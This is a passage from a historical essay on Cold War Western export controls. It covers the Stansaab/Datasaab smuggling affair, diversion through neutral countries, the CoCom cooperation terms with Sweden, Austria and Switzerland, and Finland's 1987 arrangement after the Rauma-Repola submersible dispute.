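In September 1975 Stansaab, an electronics company owned jointly by the Swedish state and the manufacturer Saab-Scania, agreed to build an air traffic control system for the Soviet airline Aeroflot. The order was worth about 320 million kronor and covered airports in Moscow, Kyiv and Mineralnye Vody. The system had to be working in time for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Stansaab needed a licence from the US Commerce Department because the system contained American components, and by the spring of 1977 the company still did not have one.

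Gunnar Hagtorn reconstructed what happened next from board minutes and interviews for the Swedish business magazine *Veckans Affärer*, in an article translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *West Europe Report* (1981). By the autumn of 1977, the finished equipment was in Stansaab's storerooms, and interest costs were mounting. On 15 September the chief executive, Gunnar Wedell, told the board that he had submitted a reduced licence application in July, which left out several functions of the main radar stations that the Americans considered sensitive. Saab-Scania's representative had his dissent entered in the minutes because Wedell had not told the board about the omissions or asked for its approval.

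Wedell also proposed shipping the equipment without a licence and calling it a "loan" until one could be arranged. The board neither agreed to this nor flatly rejected it. One member warned of extensive diplomatic consequences, and another thought the company should consult the government. The board drafted a letter telling the industry minister, Nils Åsling, that Stansaab could either break its contract with the Soviets or deliver the equipment, without a licence or with other parts in place of the licensed ones. Nobody signed or sent the letter.

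The Americans approved the reduced application in October 1977, on condition that they received reports on the deliveries. Stansaab began shipping late that autumn. Hagtorn concluded that the company was in breach of the licence from then on, because the licensed equipment could not have made up a working system. Neither the application nor the licence included the extractors for the primary radar, which process its signals so that controllers can follow aircraft on their screens. A transponder answers the ground station's signal and identifies the aircraft, but controllers need primary radar and its extractor to guide an aircraft without one. The ability to track such aircraft also helps to explain the American concern, since an air force most wants to track aircraft that do not identify themselves.

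Some board members later played down the extractors. One of them, Lennart Lübeck, who also worked at the Ministry of Industry, agreed that the licence plainly excluded them but maintained that the system would have worked without them. According to Hagtorn, the licensed system would not have worked under Soviet conditions. He thought it absurd that both Stansaab and its Soviet customer could have missed this, and the only other explanation he saw was that Stansaab had always intended to deliver more than the licence allowed.

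His own reporting suggests a milder version of the second. Around the turn of the year Stansaab's chief executive went to Washington and reportedly came back saying that the Americans were now ready to license the sensitive equipment too. If the company believed this, it might have shipped first and expected permission to follow. But Stansaab bought some of the components in the United States, relabelled them and smuggled them to Moscow with the help of Soviet diplomats, which a company expecting a licence would hardly have needed to do.

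The smuggling came to light in October 1980. By then Stansaab had merged with Saab-Scania's computer division to form Datasaab, which the telecommunications company Ericsson bought early in 1981. In April 1984 Ericsson agreed to pay a $3.12 million fine for breaching American export controls, less than a tenth of the contract's value. The Swedish government also had to answer American demands and settle a dispute over defence cooperation. In Sweden, the affair drew criticism in the parliament's Committee on the Constitution, as Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Fred och säkerhet* (2002) records.

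Swedish and American accounts differed over what kind of offence this was. The Americans considered it an illegal transfer of militarily sensitive technology to the Soviet Union, and some alleged that the system had supported the invasion of Afghanistan. Stansaab's defenders said the system was civilian, and even Hagtorn acknowledged that the company had broken no Swedish law. He criticised his own government as strongly as the company, because it had guaranteed the delivery reports and then failed to make sure the Americans received them. Persson and Ångquist (2024), in *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik*, a student paper from Lund University, compare the two sides' accounts and conclude that each side's account largely reflected its own interests. They regard the Reagan administration's wish for stricter controls as the main influence on how the affair was understood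 and handled.

That wish can explain why the affair became so important, but not the breach itself, which is hard to dispute given the minutes and the smuggling. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen dates the stricter American controls to 1980, under Carter rather than Reagan, and says Datasaab showed Sweden how seriously the United States took them. The system's military value is much less certain than the breach. The three airports were all far from Afghanistan, although military transport aircraft could have flown through the airspace they served.

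### The VAX seizure and the American response

After the Datasaab case, in which a well-known manufacturer exceeded its licence, the next scandal involved traders who used Sweden only as a route. In 1983, customs officers at Hamburg and Helsingborg seized parts of VAX computers made by the American company Digital Equipment. These computers were powerful enough for engineering design and controlling industrial processes, and small enough to ship in containers. A West German dealer, Richard Müller, had organised the purchase through the South African firm that first received them.

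A Swedish import certificate could not have stopped the original sale, because on paper the buyer was in South Africa. By the time the crates reached northern Europe, they were goods in transit, which customs officers seldom opened. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which describe visits to six European countries early in 1986, found that publicity about cases like this one had done much to change Swedish attitudes to export controls. Diverters, rather than Sweden's major manufacturers, were generally the problem. They were setting up companies in Sweden solely to re-export forbidden technology, and the country had few laws it could use against them.

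Western governments were also learning more about the demand for such goods. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the 1979 and 1980 editions of the Soviet Union's "shopping list" of Western technology, known as the Farewell papers. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites American analysts who thought that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence accounted for about 70 percent of the most significant military-related items acquired from the West. These included computers and microelectronics as well as classified weapons parts. Soviet defence ministries had to report regularly on how well they were using the technology. The buyers in the VAX case were therefore part of an organised and well-funded effort that Western governments could not expect to stop after one seizure.

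In 1981, as one of several Reagan administration measures to tighten controls, the US Customs Service began Operation Exodus, a campaign to find and seize illegal exports of high technology. It assigned more officers to inspect cargo at American ports and airports, and increased American requests for help from customs services abroad. In one embarrassing case, officers boarded an Aeroflot airliner at Dulles airport, outside Washington, and seized three crates that turned out to contain only goods not under embargo, including spare parts for a fertilizer factory. According to Time's *Halting strategic exports*, the Soviets denounced this as a "bandit operation". Inspection also came too late to help when a diverter had a valid licence for the first leg of the journey, as could happen when goods went through an apparently harmless buyer.

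Licensing had a wider effect because it applied to honest buyers too. European companies told the National Academies that approval within a month or two was unusual and that delays of six months were frequent. Applicants also complained of lost applications, technically incompetent questions and decisions sent to Europe by surface mail because a clerk had not noticed that the applicant was abroad, so not all of the delay was deliberate pressure. But the delays harmed Swedish and Austrian firms just as much whether or not Washington intended them, and gave their governments good reason to want faster treatment.

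In January 1985 President Reagan gave the Defense Department authority to review licence applications for sales to selected non-communist countries. Until then the Commerce Department had handled most such sales, and the Defense Department had concentrated on exports to communist countries. The order added a second reviewer that was more worried about diversion and less interested in promoting exports. Europeans called it the "15-country list" and greatly resented that it included European countries.

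### Sweden: the defence procurement agency as inspector

Sweden stood to lose access to American military technology and to components for its civilian industry. Its defence procurement agency, the Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), spent about 30 percent of its equipment payments abroad in the first half of the 1980s. FMV placed nearly 40 percent of its foreign orders by value in the United States, according to Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Samverkan med andra länder* (2002). Sweden's dependence was greater than these figures suggest, because Swedish-built weapons such as the Viggen fighter also used American technology, which gave the United States an effective veto over their re-export. Neutrality made these supplies more important, since Sweden had no allies and relied on a strong defence of its own to make its policy credible.

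In 1982 the Swedish government gave FMV a task it had declined to take on in 1967, issuing end-use certificates for companies that wanted to import sensitive American computers or related technology. Each certificate stated who would use the equipment and for what. FMV staff checked the company's premises before the United States granted the licence, and returned every 12 months to check that the equipment was still there. This was a considerable improvement on a delivery verification, but a computer could be in Moscow for most of a year before an annual visit showed that it was missing.

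FMV was well suited to the work because its technical staff could recognise a controlled computer and it was used to handling American secrets. It also had a strong interest in doing the job well, because another case like Datasaab could have disrupted its own purchases. But the programme covered imports from the United States, so it did little about goods that only passed through Sweden.

Sweden's general export-ban regulation of 1950, which had stayed in force after the break with CoCom, lapsed in 1984. By early 1986 Sweden had announced additional regulations to make it harder for diverters to operate in the country. It still described its policy as neutral, and consulted closely with Austria and Switzerland so that the three countries' controls would be roughly alike. The Soviet Union was not persuaded, and kept criticising Sweden for "catering" to the Americans.

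### Austria and Switzerland

In 1984 American officials warned Austria that it could lose access to advanced American technology if diversion through the country continued. At the end of that year the Austrian government adopted a new export control policy, with legislation to carry it out. Under this system, Austria enforced the country of origin's re-export conditions, so Austrian law now also required a re-export licence for an American computer that needed one under US law.

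The government called this policy "autonomous". Austrian officials told the National Academies that neutrality made it politically impossible to accept CoCom's lists as a whole. They did not share the American view of the need for export controls, but respected the right of the United States to decide what its own security required. This reasoning allowed Austria to enforce American restrictions without endorsing them. In one way, the policy left Austria less independent than adopting the lists would have, because Austria had agreed to follow other countries' changes as they made them. If it had adopted the lists, it could have decided when to amend its own version.

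Austria had strong economic reasons both to resist Western controls and to comply with them. Exports made up about 35 percent of its national product, and officials said the country could keep control of its own fate only if it stayed neutral and economically stable. Austrian manufacturers complained that tracking the American parts in their products and applying to re-export them took too much time, and some were looking for non-American suppliers.

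Switzerland had less to change because its government had issued import certificates since 1951. But its manufacturers used American components and technology, so slower American licensing also threatened them. By early 1986 Switzerland, like Sweden and Austria, had adopted policies and procedures resembling those of CoCom members. The Swiss could present this as compatible with neutrality, which in their view did not extend to trade. Many of the Europeans who met with the National Academies thought that all three countries were now less of a problem than the fast-growing economies of East Asia, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

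### What the American visitors found in 1986

The National Academies' delegation visited Austria and Sweden but not Switzerland. Its meetings were off the record, and American embassy staff generally did not attend the ones with companies, so people could complain freely. The delegation could not measure how much diversion was taking place, and officials in both countries were sensitive about the subject. The visits are therefore better evidence of what the authorities could and could not do than of how much technology was diverted.

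Goods in transit were the hardest to control. Because they never formally entered the country, the buyer needed no import certificate and might have no local address for an inspector to visit. Austrian customs officers were uneasy about seizing such shipments, partly because Austria was neutral and partly because it had long been a trading nation. They could act if the goods were mislabelled, but a careful diverter could label a crate correctly, and customs had too few staff to find suspect shipments without a tip-off. Austria and the United States had recently signed a revised customs agreement, which gave the Americans a better channel for passing on tips.

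Even when they received a tip, the authorities might have no legal ground for holding the goods. Neutral countries had no specific obligation to stop a shipment that had already left its country of origin. The United States could often only ask the local government to delay the shipment while officials looked for a legal reason to stop it. Success therefore depended on goodwill and speed, and a diverter could make it harder to act in time by shipping on a Friday or through several countries in quick succession.

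CoCom members had many of the same weaknesses. West German law also limited what officers could do with goods in transit, and most governments had little interest in speculative searches and lacked the staff for them. The United States was asking Austria to enforce a kind of re-export control that France and West Germany did not apply. This strengthened the neutrals' complaint that the Americans were singling them out, though the Americans could reply that a company in Paris was at least subject to French controls based on CoCom's lists.

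### Did Sweden adapt or give in?

In *Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap*, Mörth and Sundelius regard Sweden's response as a successful adjustment by a small industrial country. The Social Democratic government, in office from 1982, worked informally with industry to meet the American demands in ways that were acceptable to Swedish voters and compatible with the country's neutrality policy. There was little public debate, which Mörth and Sundelius consider typical of the Swedish habit of settling critical questions by consensus.

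The history of the Letters of Assurance supports the view that Sweden recovered some authority over its own territory by cooperating. It had lost authority when the government stayed out of export controls after 1967, because Swedish firms then had to answer directly to the Americans. Once FMV began inspecting imported computers, a Swedish agency was doing at least part of the checking. Sweden cooperated without joining CoCom or signing a treaty.

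The opposing argument is that Sweden gave the Americans most of what they wanted and kept only the appearance of independence. The United States decided which of its computers were sensitive, and FMV inspected Swedish companies to meet American concerns. Swedish officials and companies told the National Academies that they disliked the American re-export rules but obeyed them and would continue to. This gap between policy and presentation had a precedent. After the 1951 understanding, the American ambassador reported home that Sweden had made its greatest departure yet from neutrality, while the Swedish government did not even inform the parliament's advisory council on foreign affairs.

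The lack of public debate may therefore show either that Swedes broadly agreed with the policy or that few of them knew enough to object. By the mid-1980s, however, the government could no longer hide the policy as it had in the 1950s. The press had published Stansaab's board minutes, customs officers had publicly seized the VAX computers, and the Soviet Union was complaining openly.

Sweden gave up a great deal of control over American goods, but it had never had a strong claim to resell them against the seller's wishes. The 1982 inspections did not restrict Swedish firms' sales of their own technology. Many firms reacted by trying to design American parts out of their products, which would free them from the re-export rules. They admitted to the visiting Americans that there were limits to how much they could do this, because the United States was too important a market to abandon.

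## 1984–1990: faster US licences in exchange for controls, and how Finland agreed

In the early 1980s Sweden inspected imported computers and Austria enforced other countries' re-export conditions, both hoping for faster American licensing. Nobody had settled how much control was enough or what a cooperating country would receive. During the decade CoCom defined five elements that an effective control system needed, and in 1985 the US Congress offered non-member states with comparable controls the same licensing treatment as CoCom members. Finland had avoided any agreement with the Americans for nearly four decades, but it accepted the exchange in 1987, after the Americans had stopped processing licences for goods bound for Finland.

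### The five elements

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists the elements that CoCom wanted non-member states to adopt:

1. Acceptable import certificates and delivery verifications (IC/DV). The government needed officials who knew the buyers and customs officers who recorded deliveries.
2. Control of re-exports. It had to stop traders from reselling listed goods from CoCom countries to the East, which required a licensing law that covered foreign-made goods.
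3. Control of indigenous exports. It had to restrict listed types of goods that its own companies made, even if they contained nothing foreign.
4. Cooperation in checks before licensing and after shipment. It had to help establish whether a buyer was genuine and, later, whether the machine was still where it should be.
5. Cooperation in enforcement. This included policing free-trade zones and goods in transit, which customs officers in neutral countries had been reluctant to touch.

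As in 1951, governments most resisted controls on exports of their own products. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) found that no agreement reached by then came close to what the United States wanted. The agreements with the European neutrals covered selected categories of goods from CoCom countries and in most cases did not cover the neutrals' own products.

According to the same study, the Americans had proposed even more ambitious aims. They wanted non-member states to monitor how customers in the Soviet Union and the other Warsaw Pact countries used CoCom goods after an approved re-export. The five elements contain no such explicit demand, and Swedish or Austrian inspectors would probably not have got regular access to Soviet computer centres.

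Switzerland made its own decisions on export licences, but by 1990 it let other governments see what it had approved. If an export involved foreign goods or components, the Swiss gave a copy of the licence to any government that asked. Swiss officials told a delegation from the National Academies that the United States asked for these copies, called "Swiss blues", most often, and that West Germany, Britain and France also asked routinely.

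### How CoCom divided up the non-members

CoCom's Subcommittee on Export Controls reviewed about 20 non-member states and grouped them by their relationship to CoCom and the quality of their controls. New Zealand and Australia, which had not yet joined, shared CoCom's aims. South Korea and South Africa also shared them but lacked adequate controls. The subcommittee thought that Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share the aims but applied some controls, and that Singapore, Malaysia and India neither shared the aims nor applied controls to any great extent. It had too little information to classify Hong Kong. The last group was made up of countries ideologically attached to the communist states.

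In September 1985 the members agreed to coordinate their contacts with these countries, as Jensen-Eriksen recounts. They later divided up a number of newly industrialising countries, with one member taking the main responsibility for approaching each country and others supporting it. A permanent working group followed the negotiations. CoCom called the programme the Third Country Initiative and later Third Country Cooperation. Members also promised to support any agreement one of them reached and to use the controls the non-member set up.

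In practice the United States did most of the negotiating, with occasional help from other members. Some of them were reluctant to open formal talks, mainly because they disliked the demands' extraterritorial reach. The National Academies found that American officials largely overlooked this, partly because they doubted that their partners would insist on all five elements. For the United States, a weak agreement could have been worse than none, because other members were supposed to support it and the non-member could cite it as proof of good behaviour.

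### What Section 5(k) promised

Section 5(k) of the U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as amended in 1985 and 1988, made the State Department responsible for negotiating with other countries, including those outside CoCom, about which goods to restrict and when to allow exceptions. If a country agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to that country like exports to CoCom members.

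The phrase "comparable in practice" suited neutral governments because they could meet the standard without joining CoCom or endorsing its lists. But the section also required an agreement, so a government that only told the Americans about a policy it claimed to have adopted independently, as Sweden had in 1951, might not qualify.

Officials and businessmen called the resulting treatment "Gold Card" status. American negotiators regarded the licensing benefits as bargaining tools and promised to grant them in steps, as a country made progress on the five elements. This is a little hard to reconcile with the law, which entitled a country whose agreement met the standard to the same treatment as a member. The negotiators could argue that controls were not comparable in practice until they were working. Granting the benefits in steps also protected them against a government that passed an export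 law, received the benefits and then failed to enforce the law.

The National Academies listed nine benefits and the dates on which the US government announced them for each country:

| Benefit | Austria | Finland | Singapore | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-COM: general licence for less sensitive controlled goods | 1 Dec 1987 | 26 Aug 1987 | 21 Oct 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
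| GCG: general licence for sales to government agencies | 1 Dec 1987 | 15 Nov 1988 | 21 Oct 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
| G-CEU: general licence for sales to government-controlled bodies | – | 15 Nov 1988 | – | 17 July 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
| Licence decisions within 15 days, or 30 if extended | 1 Mar 1988 | 26 Aug 1987 | – | – | 28 Aug 1987 |
| Re-export of less advanced goods to China without US approval | 1 Dec 1987 | 15 Nov 1988 | – | – | 28 Aug 1987 |
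| Enhanced distribution licence, covering more advanced goods | – | 15 Nov 1988 | – | – | 20 June 1986 |
| G-CoCom: general licence for goods that members could sell to the East after only notifying CoCom | – | 11 July 1989 | – | – | 11 July 1989 |
| Re-export of most controlled goods to CoCom and other listed countries without US approval | – | 7 July 1989 | – | – | 7 July 1989 |
| GCT: general licence for nearly all controlled goods in trade among CoCom members | – | – | – | – | – |

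Given how licensing worked by 1990, the National Academies thought that only four of the benefits were worth much: the enhanced distribution licence, the re-export exceptions, G-CoCom and GCT. A distribution licence let an American company supply approved distributors and users repeatedly without a new application for each shipment. The re-export exception for CoCom countries let a Finnish firm sell most controlled American equipment to a West German customer without applying to Washington. GCT would have eased licensing the most, but it was still a proposal at the end of 1990, and no country outside CoCom was eligible for it.

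By this measure Sweden had received almost nothing. It had G-COM and G-CEU, which the US government was abolishing as outdated, and a general licence for sales to its government agencies. Singapore, whose agreement dates from 1987, had only two of these three. Austria had the exception for China and was due to receive the rest of the Swiss and Finnish package by the end of 1990.

Jensen-Eriksen writes that only Switzerland obtained 5(k) status before Finland, but Sweden received its three benefits almost six weeks before Finland received any. He may be counting a country's recognised status rather than individual licences. Sweden soon fell behind. In November 1988, a Finnish diplomat in Washington reported that the Swedes had complained to the US government when they realised that the other two neutrals had a better deal. That month Finland received four more benefits, including the enhanced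 distribution licence.

Congress also gave some of the benefits of cooperation to countries that did not cooperate. A 1988 law expanded the general licence for non-communist countries to cover almost everything that G-COM did. It also ended the need for American approval to re-export most foreign products in which controlled American parts made up 25 percent or less of the value, whether or not the exporting country cooperated with CoCom. These changes helped American exporters but left American negotiators with less to offer.

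In 1988 Congress created a certification separate from the 5(k) benefits. The Commerce Department had to determine which countries ran an effective export control system, judging them on deterrent penalties, technical expertise in licensing, trained enforcement officers, documents for tracking goods, and the exchange of information about violations. With limited exceptions, exports to a certified country would need no licence. CoCom members were eligible too, but the National Academies reported in 1991 that the executive branch had not certified any country. Even with every 5(k) benefit, Finland would therefore have been treated roughly like France or West Germany, whose purchases of the most sensitive goods still needed American licences.

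American law gave negotiators a reason to worry about non-member states' exports of their own products. If the Soviet Union could freely buy a comparable product elsewhere, the president could keep the American control for national security reasons, but he had to seek an agreement with the supplying country. If he had none within six months, or eighteen with an extension, the Commerce Department had to drop its licence requirement. A non-member state that went on selling its own product could therefore end the American control on similar goods. If it agreed to stop, it could buy the American version without a licence.

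### Finland's own controls

Finland had blocked re-exports of Western goods since the 1950s while selling the Soviet Union tankers, copper and other products of its own. By 1981 it was selling the Soviet Union much more electronics. Finland was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, after West Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Nokia, then a large conglomerate, was probably the leading Western supplier of Soviet telecommunications equipment.

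The Finnish government already had the means to control this trade. Finland traded with the Soviet Union under official agreements that set quotas, and companies needed permission to export anything under them. The Bank of Finland handled the payments. Finnish officials told the US embassy in 1986 that the system existed to monitor the quotas and the share of Finnish content in the exports. This was true, since both mattered for employment and the balance of payments. But by refusing exports with too little Finnish content, officials could also stop the resale of American computers without mentioning CoCom.

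Soviet intelligence officers tried to get around these controls. In 1975 the KGB had six officers in Helsinki assigned to collecting scientific and technical information, compared with nine in London and 22 in Paris. The Finnish security police, Supo, noticed the effort intensify in the mid-1970s, and an internal Supo memorandum from 1979 suggested that "substantial amounts" of embargoed Western technology were reaching the Soviet Union through Finland. Supo cooperated with American and British intelligence and quietly had Soviet officers sent home when it caught them. Its work was easier because a small group of large companies dominated Soviet trade, and they had too much Western business to risk for one illegal sale. According to Supo, some smaller firms, which had less to lose, did sell embargoed goods.

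The Finnish embassy in Washington had been helping companies with their American licence applications. In 1981 it asked the foreign ministry for permission to stop, because it feared that the government would seem responsible if a company later broke American rules. The ministry agreed. Any promises that companies made to the Americans were a private matter, although Finnish officials often knew about them. Sweden had tried much the same approach after 1967, with its Letters of Assurance.

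### Night sights and telephone exchanges

Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who designed much of the Reagan administration's technology policy, made this position harder to hold. In March 1984 the Finnish armed forces wanted to buy American night sights for their anti-tank missiles. Aimo Pajunen, the senior official at Finland's defence ministry, went to Washington to discuss the deal, and Perle extended the talks to high-technology exports. According to Finnish documents described by DefenceTalk, Perle was prepared to refuse the sights unless Finland joined the restrictions on the Soviet Union. The Finnish ambassador complained that the Americans were holding the deal "hostage".

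Perle pointed to the Swedish defence procurement agency's inspections and asked Finland to adopt a similar system. The Finns refused, but they tightened their customs regulations on transit trade and added military electronics to their list of export-controlled armaments. Åke Wihtol, a leading Finnish diplomat, later told Perle that these changes reflected the greater attention that embargo questions were receiving. By 1986 the pressure had produced tighter controls on goods in transit and military equipment, but not on the civilian electronics that worried Perle most.

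Perle was particularly concerned about Nokia's digital telephone exchanges. The Soviet telephone network was so backward that, as late as 1987, all of Moscow could receive only 16 long-distance calls at once. Better exchanges would help civilians, but American and Soviet officials also regarded telecommunications networks as part of military command. In 1984 the European members of CoCom reluctantly agreed to restrict sales of such equipment, on condition that CoCom relaxed the restrictions in 1988. Perle told the Finns that he could not easily hold the allies to this agreement if Finland remained free to sell exchanges to Moscow.

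Nokia tried to limit the number of American components in its Soviet orders, which reduced the reach of American re-export rules. Its chief executive, Kari Kairamo, also dealt personally with Soviet and American officials. His main Soviet contact was Viktor Vladimirov, a senior KGB officer who worked in Helsinki as a diplomat and could get messages to the Soviet leadership. Kairamo took Vladimirov hunting and entertained Perle and the American ambassador, Rockwell Schnabel. He had to persuade the Americans that Nokia would not pass on their technology, and the Soviets that Western governments would not use Nokia's equipment to listen to Soviet communications.

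After a sailing trip along the Finnish coast in the summer of 1984, Perle wrote to thank Kairamo and said he believed they could solve Nokia's problems with little harm to the company. Nokia's sales of communications equipment to the Soviet Union grew greatly during the decade. The most important product was the DX 200 exchange, which Nokia sold to the Soviet Union before selling it in the West. The two sides also set up joint production, which could have transferred the manufacturing knowledge that the Bucy report had said was most worth protecting. But the Soviet side did little of the work, and in 1987 a Soviet minister complained that the DX 200 did not contain a single Soviet-made screw.

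### The two submersibles

Kairamo's methods did not work for Rauma-Repola, then Finland's most important exporter. In 1983 Soviet representatives asked the company to build two small research submersibles for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that could dive to six kilometres, deep enough to reach most of the ocean floor. Companies in Canada, France and Sweden had bid and then withdrawn, most likely because of political pressure, according to Inventing Europe's *Cold War hot water*. If so, Finland was taking an order that companies in two CoCom countries and another neutral had given up, the kind of substitution that had worried the Americans since 1949.

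Rauma-Repola's chief executive, Tauno Matomäki, told CIA officers at the US embassy about the project soon after the first Soviet visit, and the company counted about a dozen meetings with the agency between 1984 and 1986. The Americans asked detailed questions but raised no objection. They seem to have doubted that the vessels would work, because the company planned to make the hulls of cast steel instead of the usual titanium. Rauma-Repola had some doubts too, but it signed the contract in May 1985 and told the embassy within days.

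The company planned to avoid embargoed components, and some foreign firms would not have supplied them anyway. The American company 3M, the leading producer of the buoyant foam needed for deep dives, refused to sell it, so the Finnish firm Exel made it instead. Another Finnish company, Hollming, developed the electronics, according to Inventing Europe's *MIR submersible preparing to dive off the coast of west Africa, 1987*. 3M's refusal may have been good policy for the foam alone, but it left the Americans with less legal control over the finished vessels, which were now largely Finnish.

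In February 1986 the US government changed its mind, apparently because officials realised that the steel submersibles might work. Perle said the earlier information had never reached "the right people", meaning the Defense Department. American experts went to Finland and warned that the Soviets could use the vessels to cut Western communications cables, remove the devices the United States used to track Soviet submarines, or install devices of their own. To help explain the danger, US officials gave President Mauno Koivisto a copy of Tom Clancy's novel *The Hunt for Red October*.

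Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract. It complained, with some reason, that it had told the Americans everything for two years and that they had caused the dispute by failing to respond. By Matomäki's account, CIA officers replied that companies that ignored their recommendations had gone bankrupt. When the company still refused, the Americans turned to the Finnish government. Schnabel told Koivisto that the United States had frozen licence applications for goods destined for Finland and would not resume processing them until the two sides settled the case.

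The freeze gave Finnish companies that had no part in the two vessels a strong interest in the dispute, because they needed American components. Finnish diplomats and industrialists feared that other Western countries would also stop supplying these companies. Vice President George Bush wrote to Koivisto that Finland had adapted well to the stricter controls on high technology, but that this contract threatened "global security". Koivisto answered in August 1986 that Rauma-Repola was a private company and that his government had neither the legal means nor the wish to interfere. He was ready to guarantee that embargoed Western technology would not pass through Finland to the Soviet bloc, but he would not forbid sales of Finnish technology. A ban would have been hard to reconcile with neutrality and might have upset Moscow.

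In his answer, he accepted control of re-exports but rejected control of indigenous exports, as Finland had done in the 1950s. The Americans, however, could now offer Finland something substantial for going further. The Finns had earlier turned down Danish and West German suggestions of agreements between governments. Schnabel now explained that Gold Card status required an "intergovernmental understanding", but American officials indicated that an exchange of letters would be enough.

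### The letters of June 1987

The Americans eventually agreed that Rauma-Repola could deliver the two submersibles if it reduced their technical performance, delayed delivery and accepted no further orders of this kind. In June 1987 Wihtol, Kairamo and Matomäki went to Washington to complete the wider arrangement. By then Wihtol was the foreign ministry's highest-ranking civil servant, and Kairamo was chairman of the Confederation of Finnish Industries as well as head of Nokia. The two governments recorded the arrangement in letters between Wihtol and Allan Wendt of the State Department and in agreed minutes of the talks, all of which they kept confidential. Wihtol had noted beforehand that it would not be legally binding but would have the "same significance" in practice.

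The Finns accepted official controls on re-exports, and American officials suggested changes to the forms that companies would fill in. For Finnish-made goods, the letters limited the government's role to "information and consultations", so it could still argue that it had no power to forbid such exports. The two governments gave the more sensitive work to the Confederation of Finnish Industries, a private association of manufacturers. It would be the normal channel for information about high-technology trade, including exports of Finnish products, and would tell the US embassy as early as possible about potential sales of goods at CoCom's level.

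Under this system, a Finnish company applied to the Finnish authorities for an export licence, and they sent the application to the Confederation. Its staff checked whether the goods contained CoCom-controlled technology and picked out suspicious applications. The licensing authorities then quietly refused exports that would have broken CoCom's rules. Customs officers inspected shipments, the Bank of Finland looked for unusual payments, and Supo watched the less reputable traders. If the Soviet Union objected, the government could say that it had signed no treaty and restricted no Finnish technology, and that manufacturers were free to talk to the American embassy.

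The letters also promised that Finnish authorities would "take an active role" in making sure that the consultations worked, which made the government's distance from the screening look rather artificial. Jensen-Eriksen concludes that the authorities were indirectly controlling exports of Finnish products and helping to pass information about them to the Americans. This is persuasive, since a company that knew the government stood behind the Confederation's advice would have had little reason to ignore it.

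Giving the task to industry had practical advantages, because the Confederation's staff had close contact with the manufacturers and its members wanted the benefits to continue. It also created a conflict of interest. Kairamo led both the association that screened exports and one of the country's largest high-technology exporters, and established companies had long been able to keep newcomers out of Soviet trade. The Confederation could have used the screening to protect its leading members, but Jensen-Eriksen reports no case of this.

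Finland received its first two licensing benefits in August 1987, about two months after the Washington talks, and had eight of the nine by July 1989. By then it could buy American technology about as easily as Western European members of CoCom could. The United States made a similar offer in September 2024, when it imposed new controls on some advanced technology and exempted exports to countries with comparable controls. It added Finland to the exempt countries on 17 September, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's announcement, *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*.

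Rauma-Repola lost the most. It built no more submersibles, despite enquiries from several parts of the world, and told the press that production had ended for lack of orders. Matomäki believed the company had lost what could have become a major business. The two vessels, Mir-1 and Mir-2, made their first test dives off West Africa late in 1987, and after the Cold War their crews explored the wrecks of the Titanic and the Russian submarine Kursk.

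Finland's formal independence from CoCom also had legal consequences. A court convicted two businessmen of treason for selling the Soviet Union computers and other advanced equipment they had bought in the West. In the summer of 1991 the Finnish Supreme Court overturned the convictions and freed them, because Finland had not committed itself to CoCom's rules and breaking them therefore could not be treason. The two men still had to pay fines for violating Finland's own export regulations.

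### How much was leaking through Finland?

American officials repeatedly told the Finns in private that no substantial amount of classified technology had leaked to the Soviet Union through Finland in the mid-1980s. This is fairly credible, because they were pressing Finland for stricter controls and would have gained by claiming the opposite. It does not rule out smaller leaks. Supo's 1979 memorandum had described a serious problem, and the two businessmen had clearly found a way through. Jensen-Eriksen thinks that Finnish controls may have been more effective than those of Sweden or Austria, and says that the channel the agreement closed had never been fully open.

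He offers several reasons why the Americans kept pressing anyway. One was Perle's worry about holding the allies to stricter rules. American officials also expected the Soviets to turn more often to neutral countries as CoCom tightened its controls. And an agreement with one neutral put pressure on the others, whose companies would otherwise wait longer for American goods. Sweden's complaint about its inferior benefits supports this last reason.

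These reasons mostly concern what Finland might sell in future, so they applied even without past diversion. They also suggest that the Americans gained more from the Confederation's early warnings about Finnish products than from further controls on re-exports, because the existing controls were already fairly good. But Finland kept selling the Soviet Union a great deal of advanced equipment. The arrangement gave the Americans a chance to object before a sale, so that they would not learn too late about another project like the submersibles.

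### A reward from one country

American pressure could be strong, as the Finnish case shows, but CoCom as a whole offered no common economic reward to countries that adopted the five elements and imposed no real penalty on those that didn't. According to the National Academies, most members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to non-communist countries, apart from munitions and items useful for making nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or missiles. Many lacked the staff to treat one such country differently from another. Austria could therefore have bought much the same equipment from France whether or not it cooperated.

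The National Academies' 1987 study warned that a country might profit by staying outside as "an island of unrestricted trading activity", and argued that the cooperating countries could prevent this only by strictly controlling their exports to it. But each of them had a commercial reason to leave those controls to the others. In 1990 Belgian officials told the National Academies that they found it hard to justify controls on exports to non-member states when many other CoCom members plainly had none. British officials preferred some programme to none, but believed that other members were allowing controlled technology to be re-exported.

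The value of faster licences therefore depended on how much a country needed American goods. Finland needed them a great deal, and also feared that other suppliers would follow the American freeze. A country that could buy Japanese or German equipment instead had less reason to agree. French industrialists said in 1990 that American rules had driven foreign firms to design products without American parts, as Swedish firms had already tried to do. Firms that succeeded had less need for the licences the United States was offering their governments.

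American re-export rules remained an obstacle, since the other members did not want to ask a non-member to enforce a claim that they themselves rejected. The 1987 study found evidence that foreign companies in CoCom countries often ignored these rules, and it listed relaxing them as one of the main inducements the United States could offer non-member states. The United States would give up little by doing so, since it could not enforce the rules well. From July 1989, companies could re-export most controlled American goods from Finland and Switzerland to CoCom countries without American permission. The law still allowed the United States to require permission for supercomputers, sensitive nuclear uses, eavesdropping equipment and particular buyers.

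## 1984–1991: Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong, Malaysia and India

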